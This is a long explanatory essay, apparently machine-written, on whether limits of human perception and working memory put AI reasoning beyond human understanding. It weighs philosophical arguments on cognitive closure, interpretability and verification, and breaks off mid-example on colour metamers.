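# Human Perceptual and Cognitive Limits and the Understanding of AI Reasoning

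## The argument and the terms it needs

Whether people can understand the reasoning of artificial intelligence (AI) systems is partly a question about the systems and partly a question about people. People take in the world through a few senses. They attend to little of it at a time, and they put the pieces together in working memory, a small store that holds a few items while a person thinks. Most current AI systems, including the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots, calculate with lists of thousands of numbers, and a person who reads such a list learns next to nothing from it. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about what follows. On the most pessimistic view, some AI reasoning lies out of human reach, and people therefore have no business trusting it. The argument for that view has five steps:

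1. People build their understanding out of limited senses, limited working memory and limited attention.
2. Some accurate models of the world need more dimensions or variables than these can hold.
3. AI systems can use such models.
4. So some AI reasoning is beyond human understanding.
5. So people cannot evaluate that reasoning and have no grounds to trust it.

Different writers supply different steps of the argument. Wolpert (2022) argues for the first in an essay on what people can discern about things they cannot even conceive. He thinks human language is "horribly limited", and he asks whether mathematics, which people ultimately formulate in language, is deeply limited too. *Unthinkable thoughts* (2024), a personal blog post, compares thought to colour vision. Dogs have two kinds of colour sensor where people have three, so they miss a red ball on green grass, and perhaps people miss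 some thoughts in the same way. *Self++* (2026), a paper on combining AI with virtual and augmented reality, combines steps 2 and 3 by suggesting that AI agents may propose solutions in high-dimensional spaces that work but that people struggle to justify or even interpret. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) addresses the worry behind step 5. It warns that institutions in fields such as military logistics and financial risk are starting to delegate judgement to systems whose reasoning they cannot fully examine.

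Steps 4 and 5 each need an extra premise. Step 4 follows only if understanding a model means holding all of it in mind at once, and people understand many things one part at a time. Step 5 follows only if nobody can evaluate or reasonably rely on reasoning they do not understand. A person could accept the first three steps and reject either premise.

### Three uses of the word "dimension"

A dimension is one of the independent numbers needed to specify a point or a state. The most familiar case is physical space, where three numbers fix a location: how far along, how far across, how far up. When people complain that they cannot imagine a fourth dimension, they usually mean a fourth direction at right angles to those three. (Whether practice can give people some feel for one is a matter for experiment.)

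But the independent numbers can measure anything. Take a house with 120 square metres of floor, 3 bedrooms, an age of 40 years, a station 2 kilometres away and a garden of 200 square metres. The list (120, 3, 40, 2, 200) is a point in a five-dimensional space, and every estate agent's window is full of such points. Nobody needs to imagine five perpendicular axes to read one. Even the geometry carries over. The distance between two points, in any number of dimensions, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

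distance = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² + d₅²)

If two houses differ by 1, 2, 2, 4 and 0 on five measurements, after sensible rescaling of the units, they are √25 = 5 apart. A buyer could use that figure to look for similar houses, and would be doing five-dimensional geometry without picturing anything.

So a model does not become hard to understand just by having more than three dimensions. But the house is an easy case because each number makes sense separately. A model is harder to understand when its variables interact, as when a large garden adds a lot to the price of a family house and almost nothing to the price of a studio flat. Five variables form 26 groups of two or more (ten pairs, ten triples, five groups of four, and all five together), and each group could have its own effect on the price. For *n* variables there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 such groups, so twenty variables form more than a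 million. Real problems may need only a few of them, and step 2 is most plausible when a problem needs many.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) illustrates this with Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi* who cuts superbly but cannot write a manual for how he does it. His best cut depends on his wrist angle, the blade's thickness, the gap between the bones, the direction of the muscle fibres and the force he applies, and the best value of each depends on all the others.

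He is also a human being, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use him in support of step 1. People evidently can act on many variables at once, even if they cannot report them. The same goes for something as ordinary as judging which objects resemble each other. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, works with 66 dimensions that researchers derived from human behaviour in such judgements, among them "valuable or precious" and "weapon-related". No one holds 66 items in working memory while deciding that a hammer is more like an axe than like a banana. Representational capacity, meaning how much structure a mind can represent at once or at all, is therefore a different quantity from the capacity of working memory, and step 1 is much safer as a claim about working memory. (The 66 dimensions describe objects;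 the paper itself cautions that they may not cover the abstractions that mathematics requires.)

The word's remaining use, for the length of the lists of numbers inside an AI model, takes some explaining.

### What a neural network is, and what its vectors are

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Suppose a network takes the five numbers for a house and returns a price. It multiplies each of the five by a weight, adds up the products, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. It does this 100 times, each time with a different set of weights, which gives 100 new numbers. It then multiplies each of these by another weight and adds up the products to get the price.

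The weights start out random, so the network's first price estimates are useless. To train the network, engineers run it on houses whose prices they know, and a program repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody decides what any of the 100 numbers in the middle should measure.

An ordered list of numbers is a vector, so the 100 numbers are an internal vector of the network. This vector is the network's representation of the house, meaning the internal state that stands for the house. The representation is 100-dimensional because it contains 100 numbers. But the network computed all of them from the same five numbers, so they add no new information about the house, and the vectors that actually occur lie on a surface of at most five dimensions inside the 100-dimensional space.

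A language model does the same kind of thing with text. It splits a sentence into words and pieces of words and assigns each piece a vector, usually thousands of numbers long. Each layer of the model then revises every vector using the others, and the final layer gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the influential hypothesis that a feature encoded in the vectors, such as "mammal" or "sarcastic", corresponds to a direction in the space of vectors. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Models appear to use these to pack in extra features, though this causes some interference between them. This packing is a main reason researchers find the vectors hard to interpret.

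Vector length is thus a poor measure of how complicated a model's reasoning is. It overstates the number of independent variables for the house, and it may understate the number of features for a language model. An AI system may "think in ten thousand dimensions" in the sense that its vectors are that long, but this doesn't determine whether anybody could follow what it does with them.

At present, people mostly cannot understand AI reasoning. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) observes that people understand the physical machinery that runs LLMs very well, but that the procedure behind a network's decisions remains hard to make out. Interpretability, the study of what an AI model's internal states represent and compute, aims to make that procedure understandable. Step 4 requires more than a present lack of understanding, since someone may understand in ten years what nobody understands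 now.

### Arguments that the gap is permanent

Cheng argues by contradiction. If someone could fully explain an LLM, a set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input. Those rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are weaker than LLMs. Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists, and that the abilities nobody can explain are the ones LLMs have and expert systems lack.

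Cheng's argument is weakest in its appeal to history. Expert systems failed with the rules that people managed to write, which leaves open whether other rules could succeed. A trained network is a finite list of arithmetic instructions that a person could in principle carry out by hand, and following them would reproduce everything the network can do. The argument makes it plausible only that no *short* set of rules would be enough. It also requires a complete account of behaviour on all inputs, a standard that nobody meets for a colleague or a thunderstorm. Cheng grants that partial and local explanations of LLMs have real scientific and safety value.

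Language may be another bottleneck. A speculative preprint, *Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields* (2026), treats language as a low-dimensional projection of a high-dimensional state. The state has *N* numbers, and a sentence conveys *k* of them, where *k* is far smaller than *N*. On its own, this limits how fast a speaker can describe the state more than how much of it they can describe. A speaker who reports 5 numbers at a time can describe a state of 1,000 numbers in 200 reports, provided that each report covers something new. But the listener then has to combine the 200 reports, and working memory again limits how well they can do that.

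*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) has a more useful definition, because it specifies what putting the pieces together would require. Under this definition, understanding a move means breaking it into a chain of steps, each with a complexity *K* no greater than a human limit *B*. A very long chain can still be understandable. A strategy is out of reach only if some step in it exceeds *B* and cannot be split. The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Experts first took the move for a mistake, but it later proved decisive. This is weak evidence, because it shows that people were slow to see the point of the move, not that they were unable to. It remains an open question whether any useful AI strategy contains a step that is too complex for people and cannot be split. Philosophers would use the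 term cognitive closure if a strategy were beyond every human mind because human ways of forming concepts could never grasp it.

### Picturing, understanding, finding, checking and trusting

"Nobody can understand it" can mean several things. Picturing something means forming a mental image of it, which people cannot do for the five axes of the house. Understanding something means being able to explain how it works and what would happen if part of it changed. An estate agent who knows why a fourth bedroom adds little to the price of a house with no garden understands something about prices, with or without a mental image. Finding an answer means producing it. Checking, or verification, means establishing that an answer is correct, whether or not one understands how it was found. Trusting an answer means relying on it without having checked it, which raises the question of what counts as a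 good reason to do so.

A small piece of arithmetic shows how far apart these can be. In *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996) the mathematician Carl Pomerance recalls a school contest that gave him five minutes to factor 8051, that is, to find smaller whole numbers whose product is 8051. The plodding method is to divide by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on through the primes, and it succeeds at the twenty-third attempt. Pomerance suspected that the setters had something cleverer in mind. As he tells it in the passage that Futility Closet's *The Clever Way* (2020) reprints, he spent a couple of minutes looking for the trick, started dividing too late, and missed the problem. The trick was this:

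8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97

Checking the answer takes one multiplication. Someone who has never heard of the difference of two squares, and who would have failed the contest as Pomerance did, can multiply 83 by 97 and be certain the factors are right, whether they came from a clever pupil, a lucky guess or a machine whose workings nobody can follow. Understanding the method also takes the line of algebra above, and even that does not explain how to spot the squares. The lecture slides *Quadratic Sieve* attribute that step to luck.

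Factoring is an easy case because anyone can check the answer with an exact test. A proposed treatment for a disease needs a trial, which may take years, and a proposed economic policy may never get a clean test. The factoring example disproves the general claim that people can check only what they could have found, but it doesn't show how many of the answers people want from AI systems can be checked as easily as the factors of 8051.

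### What evidence can test each step

| Step | Evidence that bears on it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human limits | Measurements of perception, attention and working memory | Limits that practice, or chunking (recoding several items as one familiar unit), largely removes |
| 2. Models too large to hold | Mathematics; the models that scientists use | Small models that predict as well as large ones |
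| 3. AI use of such models | Comparisons of human and AI representations; interpretability | AI models that turn out to rely on a few familiar variables |
| 4. Reasoning beyond understanding | Philosophical arguments; attempts to teach people what an AI has learned | People who learn an AI's concepts and apply them to new cases |
| 5. No evaluation, no trust | Experiments in which people judge answers they could not produce; proofs, code and scientific results that people accept without following them | People who reliably tell good answers from bad ones without understanding the reasoning |

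Steps 4 and 5 differ in how easily evidence can overturn them. Step 4 is only the claim that *some* AI reasoning is beyond people. Teaching people one piece of AI reasoning rules out only that piece, and a failed attempt may just reflect poor teaching, so experiments can make the step more or less likely but will hardly settle it. Step 5 is the claim that people *cannot* evaluate such reasoning, and a single working method of checking refutes it wherever the method applies. If an AI system factored large numbers by a procedure that no human could ever grasp, step 4 would be true of that system, but anyone with a calculator could still evaluate its answers.

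Where no check is available, step 5 has to rest on trust. Philosophers use the term epistemic opacity for a process whose relevant steps a person does not, or cannot, know. They disagree about whether opacity rules out good grounds for relying on the process. People do rely on opaque processes in one another. MIT Media Lab's *the limits of explainability* points out that nobody should dismiss an expert skier for being unable to explain how to ski. But others can see the skier's skill, because she has repeatedly skied down slopes much like the next one.

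A track record of that kind may be less useful for judging an AI system. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that LLM abilities can have a different "shape" from human ones. A model may answer inconsistently across questions that a person would treat alike, and it may also easily produce translations that would take a person several weeks of study to learn. It is therefore hard to predict from ten good answers whether the eleventh will be good, and people who judge a model as they would a colleague will sometimes be badly wrong. This is a better reason for distrust than anything in steps 1 to 4, and it would apply equally to a model with only three variables.

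## Philosophical arguments about what humans can understand

Philosophers were arguing about permanent limits on human understanding long before neural networks existed. Their examples included space, consciousness, and a dog's inability to learn what a prime number is. Step 4 of the argument about AI depends on a similar conclusion, that some reasoning will remain beyond human understanding however long people work at it. But arguments about bats or brains may not apply to a machine that multiplies lists of numbers, and several of the best-known ones do not.

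### Space, and the experience of bats

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that space belongs to the way people perceive, so they experience whatever they see or touch as laid out in three-dimensional space. He called space the form of outer intuition, using "intuition" to mean the direct presentation of an object to the mind. He added that nobody can tell whether other thinking beings perceive under the same conditions. As a young man, he had speculated that God could have made spaces with other numbers of dimensions, and he thought a science of them would be the highest geometry a finite mind could attempt.

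Kant also held that geometry depends on intuition, because to prove something about triangles a person has to construct one, on paper or in the imagination. Nineteenth-century mathematicians dropped that requirement. In *The end of science*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) point out that mathematicians can derive the properties of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, although it is doubtful that any of them can imagine one. The corners of a square are the pairs of 0s and 1s, the corners of a cube are the triples, and the corners of a tesseract are the lists of four, which makes 16. An edge joins two corners whose lists differ in one place, so four edges meet at each corner. Since each edge has two ends, there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. Kant may have been right about what people can picture, but mathematicians can do geometry beyond that limit.

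*What is it like to be a bat?* (Nagel, 1974) describes a different limit, on understanding another creature's experience. Nagel starts from the idea that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, as there presumably is for bats. Most bats navigate by sonar, judging the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of things from the echoes of their high-frequency shrieks. A person trying to imagine this has only human experience to draw on. Someone who imagines having webbed arms and bad eyesight, catching insects in their mouth and spending the day upside down in an attic is imagining what it would be like for them to behave like a bat, and still doesn't know what it is like for the bat.

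Nagel concludes that there may be facts that humans could never represent or comprehend, "even if the species lasted for ever", because human minds cannot form the right type of concepts. He adds that intelligent bats or Martians might be just as unable to conceive of human experience, and that they would be wrong to infer from this that there is nothing it is like to be human.

The same essay explains why this gives little support to pessimism about AI. Nagel writes that a Martian scientist with no sense of sight could still understand lightning, clouds and rainbows as physical phenomena, and would miss only the way they look to people. Human scientists can likewise study the nervous systems of bats without knowing what bats experience. An AI model's computation is also open to this kind of study, because it is a series of arithmetical operations that anyone with access to the machine can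 record. If an AI system had experiences, people might never know what they were like, but that need not stop them from following its reasoning, just as a deaf person can follow a hearing mathematician's proof.

### Chomsky and Fodor on the structure of the mind

Noam Chomsky's argument grew out of his work on how children learn to talk. A child hears a limited and messy sample of sentences but learns a grammar that covers endless new ones. Chomsky's explanation is that the child's mind considers only certain kinds of grammar. That restriction makes human languages easy to learn, but it would make a quite different kind of language very hard or impossible to learn.

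Chomsky thinks science works in a similar way. People arrive at theories through what he calls a science-forming faculty, and a faculty that is good at finding some theories will be bad at finding others. In *Reflections on Language* (1975) he therefore separated problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. He suggested that the causes of human behaviour might be a mystery. According to Boudry and colleagues, he regards the existence of such limits as a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology.

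The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that if our ancestors could reproduce without understanding the universe at large, natural selection would not have favoured the brainpower to understand it. Some evolutionary models go further and suggest that selection can favour useful perceptions over accurate ones. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, cited by Boudry and colleagues, also reasoned from evolution but reached the opposite conclusion. He held that a world in which intelligent creatures evolve must be intelligible, since intelligence would otherwise have been no use to them. Neither argument establishes much. Selection may well have equipped people to understand the parts of the world that affected their survival, but this leaves open whether the same abilities work elsewhere. They evidently work for prime numbers, which our ancestors did not need to understand to survive.

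In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor argued, without appealing to evolution, that every finite cognitive system has a built-in structure, that this structure limits which representations the system can process, and that there are therefore bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". He called this condition epistemic boundedness and considered the idea of an unbounded mind incoherent. An AI system is also finite and structured, so Fodor's reasoning applies to it too. Step 4 requires only that the limits of AI systems differ from those of people, so that AI systems can represent some things people cannot.

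Even if people can always form a new sentence or a new theory, there may be many thoughts they can't think. The rules of English, for example, generate infinitely many sentences, but none in Japanese. This does English speakers little harm, because most Japanese sentences have at least a rough English equivalent. The thoughts that people are unequipped to think may or may not have rough equivalents among the thoughts they can think, and the general argument from structure doesn't establish which.

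### McGinn's definition of cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls this kind of limit cognitive closure. He defines a type of mind *M* as cognitively closed to a property *P* or a theory *T* if and only if the procedures by which *M* forms concepts cannot extend to a grasp of *P* or *T*. Closure is relative if some other type of mind could grasp the property or theory, and absolute if no possible mind could.

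McGinn infers from the limits of animal minds that human minds are also closed to some things. Armadillos can't do elementary arithmetic, a monkey may grasp what a rat cannot, and people understand things that monkeys presumably cannot, such as what an electron is. Minds, like bodies, are biological products with different strengths and limits, so he sees no reason to expect human minds to be able to understand everything.

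The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to comparing human cognitive limits with those of other animals because other animals cannot even understand the questions, as Maarten Boudry recounts in an essay for The Conversation. A dog will never wonder whether there is a largest prime number, let alone find out. People do wonder about such questions, and they can refine a question until they are able to answer it.

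McGinn had already described a mind that can ask questions it cannot answer. This mind forms ideas only by copying what it has perceived, so it can never form the concept of an atom. He calls it a Humean mind, after David Hume, who thought that human minds work this way. It might still notice that a gas in a sealed container presses harder on the walls as it warms up, and wonder why, but it could never find the answer. This example shows that Dennett's objection is not decisive. The objection still weakens the comparison with animals, because the dog's predicament is no longer a good model of the human one, and the Humean mind is imaginary.

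McGinn's own example of human closure is consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, and he argues that people have no route to a concept of that property:

- By looking inward, people find their experiences, but they do not find how the experiences depend on the brain.
- By looking at the brain, they find things arranged in space, and no spatial property seems able to explain an experience. (Here he appeals to Kant.)
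- By inference, they get from what they observe to more things of the same general kind, as when they conceive of a molecule as a very small object. To explain physical observations they need only further physical properties, so they never arrive at the one that explains consciousness.

McGinn's argument about consciousness transfers badly to AI. He says the difficulty comes from the type of problem and has nothing to do with its size. He suspects that the true theory of consciousness is fairly simple, and he thinks that descendants with much larger frontal lobes would be just as stumped. The worry about AI, by contrast, is mostly about size, since it concerns models with more interacting variables than people can hold in mind. McGinn also says that mathematical concepts do not seem to depend on perception or introspection, so people have at least one way of forming concepts that escapes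 the restrictions he describes. This exception matters for AI because the calculations inside a model are mathematical.

### Whether a wholly alien way of thinking makes sense

Donald Davidson's work leads to a more radical reply, that the pessimist's conclusion may not make sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) asks what it would mean for someone to have a conceptual scheme (a way of organising experience into concepts) that other people could not share. He ties schemes to languages, so speakers of different languages can share a scheme if one language can be translated into the other. A wholly alien scheme would then belong to a language that was largely true but nobody could translate.

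Davidson thinks that people cannot understand what it is for a sentence in a language to be true without relying on translation. An English speaker explains what it takes for the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" to be true by saying that it is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of the German. If nobody could translate any part of a supposed language, it is unclear what calling its sentences true would mean, or why anyone should take the noises for a language. Translation can partly fail, but people can identify such failures only against a background of successful translation.

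Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), accusing Davidson of a kind of idealism in which what exists depends on what people are able to think. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* formulates this idealism as the thesis that, necessarily, if something exists, there could be someone who counts as one of us and who conceives that it exists. To count as "one of us", a person must have mental capacities neither much better nor much worse than Nagel's own.

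Nagel argues against this thesis by imagining people who never pass the mental age of nine. They can talk, argue and do arithmetic, but they will never understand Gödel's theorem or the theory of relativity. Suppose one of them suggested that the world contains things none of them could ever understand. If the others accepted Davidson's view, they would call the suggestion meaningless, even though it would be true. Thomas explains in *Interpreting Nagel Mind and Cosmos* that Nagel sees no reason to limit what is real to what people can know.

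Nagel's example of people with the minds of nine-year-olds is fair, but it persuades partly because adult readers can see exactly what those people are missing. Readers can only extrapolate to their own case, and nobody can give an example of a thought that people cannot think. For AI, the open question is whether some of what a language model represents has no translation short enough for a person to use. Complete failure of translation is hardly the issue, because engineers train language models on human text and the models answer in it.

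### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch holds almost the opposite of Fodor's view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people universal explainers, meaning that humans can come to understand anything that any being can understand. He leans on the theory of computation. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run. If the brain is such a computer, then an alien or an AI system can differ from a person only in speed and memory, and people can add to both by building machines. (Some AI researchers have made a related conjecture, that people could have all AI behaviour explained to them.)

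Given enough time and memory, a person could in principle do all of a language model's computation, but in practice no one ever will. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights to produce each piece of text, which is perhaps half a word. It does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 200 billion operations. A person who did one operation every second without sleeping would complete about 2.5 billion in 80 years, so a single piece of text would take about 79 such lifetimes. The weights alone, printed at 1,000 to the page, would fill 100 million pages.

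Deutsch's defenders can reply that people can explain a process without re-enacting it. Physicists explain why a warm gas presses harder on its container using the molecules' average speed, without tracking each molecule. A good explanation leaves out most of the detail, so a person may be able to follow it in an afternoon even if the full calculation would take them more than a lifetime.

This reply is good when such an explanation exists, but universality does not guarantee that one does. The theorem about universal computers concerns carrying out instructions, and a person could carry out all 200 billion steps without understanding why the model produced that word.

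### Having a theory and grasping it

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "understand". Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of sliding between two of its meanings. In one sense, people understand a part of the world when they have a coherent and accurate account of it. In the other, they understand a theory when they grasp it intuitively, whether or not it is true. A historian can understand Ptolemy's astronomy perfectly well, although Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre. In their later paper with Taner Edis, the two philosophers call the first achievement representational access and the second imaginative understanding. The two can come apart in both directions:

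| | People grasp a theory intuitively | People do not |
|---|---|---|
| **They have the true theory** | An apple falling from a tree | Quantum mechanics, perhaps |
| **They cannot reach the true theory** | They are at home in a false one | Consciousness, according to McGinn |

Vlerick and Boudry complain that McGinn overlooks the possibility that people could find the true theory of consciousness and still be baffled by it. He describes how baffling consciousness is ("The head spins in theoretical disarray") and concludes that people cannot find the theory. The complaint is fair to the passages they quote, many of which come from McGinn's 1993 book, but less fair to his 1989 paper, where the argument about how people form concepts does bear on whether they could find the theory. Vlerick and Boudry claim only to have defeated McGinn's argument, and they grant that people may still be closed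 to some things.

A second distinction is between bare brains and scaffolded ones, which work with tools, notation and other people. Humans cannot see ultraviolet light or feel gravitational waves, but detectors turn both into pictures and graphs. Boudry and colleagues observe that whether people are "closed" to ultraviolet light depends on whether one counts the equipment.

Notation extends what people can reason about, much as detectors extend what they can see. Very few people can multiply 4,738 by 6,295 in their heads, but a schoolchild can do it with pencil and paper. The written method breaks the problem into sixteen products of single digits and some addition, and the intermediate results stay on the paper, so the child only has to remember a few digits at a time. Place-value notation makes much of this possible because its digits line up in columns, which Roman numerals do not. Mathematical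 notation also lets people work reliably with things they cannot picture, including the tesseract.

Other people also extend what a person can understand. Boudry and colleagues think that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists detected in 2012 with an enormous accelerator, but the scientific community understands it collectively. Boudry and colleagues conclude that the limits of one isolated brain are irrelevant, and that anyone who declares a problem permanently mysterious should show that no possible combination of aids would bring people closer to a solution.

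Their notion of an aid is rather broad, however. A child who multiplies on paper understands every step, and with some teaching can understand why the method works. Climate scientists understand the equations in their models but don't follow the billions of operations the computer performs. If an AI system then finds a pattern by a procedure that nobody can follow, it would be odd to say that people understand the pattern just because the system is their tool. For each part of the Higgs discovery, there is somebody who understands it. But an AI system could contribute a part that nobody understands, and adding more people to the team would not by itself help.

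The last distinction is between hard and soft limits. Boudry and colleagues expect soft limits rather than the hard ones that the term "closure" suggests: each further step takes more effort, but no particular step is impossible. They imagine alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago and report that these apes, having evolved among medium-sized objects in weak gravity, will never grasp the curvature of space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since. This is a strong reason to distrust confident claims about what people will never understand. It is weaker evidence that people will keep succeeding, because everyone remembers the successes, and a problem that no one can formulate leaves no record of failure.

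### Quantum mechanics as a test case

Quantum mechanics is a natural test case for these distinctions because physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions but say that it makes no sense. Richard Feynman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on it, said that "nobody understands quantum mechanics".

Part of the difficulty is the idea of a probability amplitude. The theory assigns each possible outcome an amplitude, which one can draw as an arrow with a length and a direction, and the probability of the outcome is the square of the arrow's length. (Mathematically, the arrow is a complex number.) When an outcome can come about in two ways that nothing distinguishes, one adds the arrows first and squares afterwards. Suppose a particle can reach a certain point on a screen through either of two slits, and the arrow for each route has length 0.1. With one slit open, the probability of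 reaching that point is 0.1² = 0.01. Common sense suggests that opening the second slit will double this to 0.02. What happens depends on the directions of the arrows:

same direction: (0.1 + 0.1)² = 0.04

opposite directions: (0.1 − 0.1)² = 0

So giving the particle a second path to a point can prevent it from reaching that point. Balls going through doorways don't behave like this, but the calculation takes one line and experiments confirm the result. People have representational access to this behavior, even if they may lack imaginative understanding of it.

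They also lack less of it than Feynman's remark suggests. Boudry and colleagues describe how physicists build up a feel for the theory, largely by borrowing from what they already know. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle is an example. Any wave that occupies only a short stretch of space, Δx, must be a mixture of waves with a range of wave numbers, Δk (the wave number measures how tightly the crests are packed):

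Δx Δk ≥ ½

There is nothing quantum about this. A very short burst of sound has no definite pitch for much the same reason. Quantum mechanics adds that a particle's momentum is *p* = ħ*k*, where ħ is a constant of nature, and the uncertainty principle follows:

Δx Δp ≥ ħ/2

A student who is familiar with waves can use them to partly understand one of quantum theory's famous oddities. Such borrowing can happen in stages. Newton explained the orbits of the planets by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain, and Ernest Rutherford later used the planets to make sense of the atom. Rutherford's picture was wrong in important ways, but physics students still learn it first and then learn why it fails. Different mathematics can also suggest different intuitions. Most physicists work with waves and vectors, but the same predictions can be made with Wigner functions, which look like ordinary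 probabilities except that they can be negative.

Boudry and colleagues write that a beginner has to trust the mathematics even for trivial results. An expert often knows roughly what the answer should be before calculating it, and can sense that an answer is wrong without always being able to say why. This partial imaginative understanding takes years of practice to acquire, so the limit seems more like increasing difficulty than an absolute barrier.

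People may not make the same progress with AI models. Quantum mechanics is strange but compact. A few principles cover an enormous range of cases, so students meet the same ideas repeatedly until they get used to them. If a model's success depends on millions of interactions that no shorter set of principles summarises, there may be nothing compact to get used to. Quantum mechanics shows that people can handle a theory they find bizarre, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they can handle an enormous one.

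### Arguments from artificial neurons and from ants

In *The Boundaries of Cognitive Closure*, Danil Kutnyy argues from the size of artificial neural networks that consciousness may be beyond human understanding. He considers a simple network trained to sort images into 100 categories. One of its neurons may receive signals through hundreds or thousands of weighted connections, and may respond to an abstract mixture of edges, colours and textures that matches nothing people recognise. He suggests that working out what the neuron does may exceed the "personbyte", the economist César Hidalgo's term for the amount of knowledge one person can hold. If a single artificial neuron exceeds that limit, layers of them are even harder to understand, and living neurons are harder still.

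Kutnyy does not supply the evidence this premise needs. He claims that interpreting a neuron is immensely complex, then suggests that it may be impossible, without reporting any attempt to do it. A single neuron may also be the wrong thing to interpret. If features correspond to directions in the space of vectors, each one is spread over many neurons, and asking what one neuron means may be like asking what the letter *e* means in a novel. The personbyte also measures only one person's capacity, so it is not evidence that a team with good tools would fail.

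Kutnyy's comparison with computer chips works against his argument. A microprocessor also has layers, from transistors through logic gates and arithmetic units up to programming languages, and people understand it by dealing with one layer at a time. Kutnyy cites a study by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017), who applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor and failed to recover how it works. But engineers designed that chip and know how it works, so the study exposed a weakness in the methods, not a limit of the human mind. The comparison does favour Kutnyy in one respect, because nobody designed the layers of a trained network to be understood, so its workings may not divide into convenient parts as a chip's do.

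In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks how people could instruct a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system whose intelligence far exceeds theirs in every area. He expects it to have options that no human could have imagined and that human concepts fit awkwardly at best. He cannot give an example because he is human, so he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to work for them and writes those humans' memoirs.

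In the first memoir the humans build bridges and spear anteaters, services that ants can appreciate. Then the colonies begin to die of a disease, and the humans can do nothing because they have never studied anything beyond their tasks. In another the humans have studied the disease but may only give the ants information. They tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infection, and the colonies die anyway. In a third the humans may act, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from its nest but may not give it an antifungal drug. In the last memoir a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to send some of them off at close to the speed of light.

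The memoirs illustrate the dilemma that closure would create. If people allowed a superintelligence to do only what they understood, they might forgo most of its benefits, and if they allowed it more, they would have little idea what they had agreed to. But the story starts from the gap that step 4 is supposed to establish. Ants have no writing, no mathematics and no way of asking a follow-up question, so Dennett's point about dogs applies even more strongly to them. Conitzer says he is assuming that superintelligence is possible, and he calls the analogy "very much broken" in some respects. He also considers the possibility that people, with language, culture and some help from AI, could eventually understand everything significant. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that, and he cites quantum physics as some evidence against it, because a century of work has brought little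 progress towards a good intuitive understanding. Boudry and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same theory, largely because they give more credit to the intuitions that experts acquire and count having the theory as an achievement in itself.

### What argument alone can establish

Each side tries to put the burden of proof on the other. Boudry and colleagues want the pessimist to show that no possible combination of aids, including ones not yet invented, could solve a given problem. They add that McGinn would need to know a good deal about consciousness to know that people can never understand it. Conitzer wants the optimist to show that nothing significant is beyond what people could learn. Nobody could meet either demand, because the first requires a survey of all future tools and the second a survey of all truths.

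These arguments show only that limits on human understanding are possible, since nothing about reality guarantees that human concepts will fit it, and that some limits are likely, since brains are finite and lives are short. The calculations about language models show that a person can run out of time long before reaching the limits of what they could understand in principle. But philosophical argument alone does not establish how many interacting variables are too many, which tools would help, or whether a particular piece of AI reasoning is beyond human understanding. Fodor's argument, for example, does not depend on whether people can hold a handful of items in working memory or four hundred.

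## How evolution and the senses select what people perceive

Colour vision shows how much the senses leave out, because the loss can be counted. A light's spectrum is the amount of power it carries at each wavelength. Measured every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700, roughly the range people can see, the spectrum is a list of 31 numbers. The human eye has three types of cone cell for daylight vision, sensitive mainly to short, medium and long wavelengths. Each cone responds to the total light reaching it, weighted by how strongly that type of cone absorbs each wavelength, so its response does not record which wavelengths were present. The eye therefore reduces the 31 numbers to three, one for each type of cone.

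Two lights with different spectra can therefore produce the same three totals and look identical. Vision scientists call such lights metamers. The table shows a pair. It divides the spectrum into five bands and uses invented round numbers for the sensitivities.

| | Blue | Blue-green | Green | Orange | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-wave cones | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium-wave cones | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
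| Long-wave cones | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **Power in light A** | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Power in light B** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Multiplying each sensitivity by the power in its band and adding up gives:

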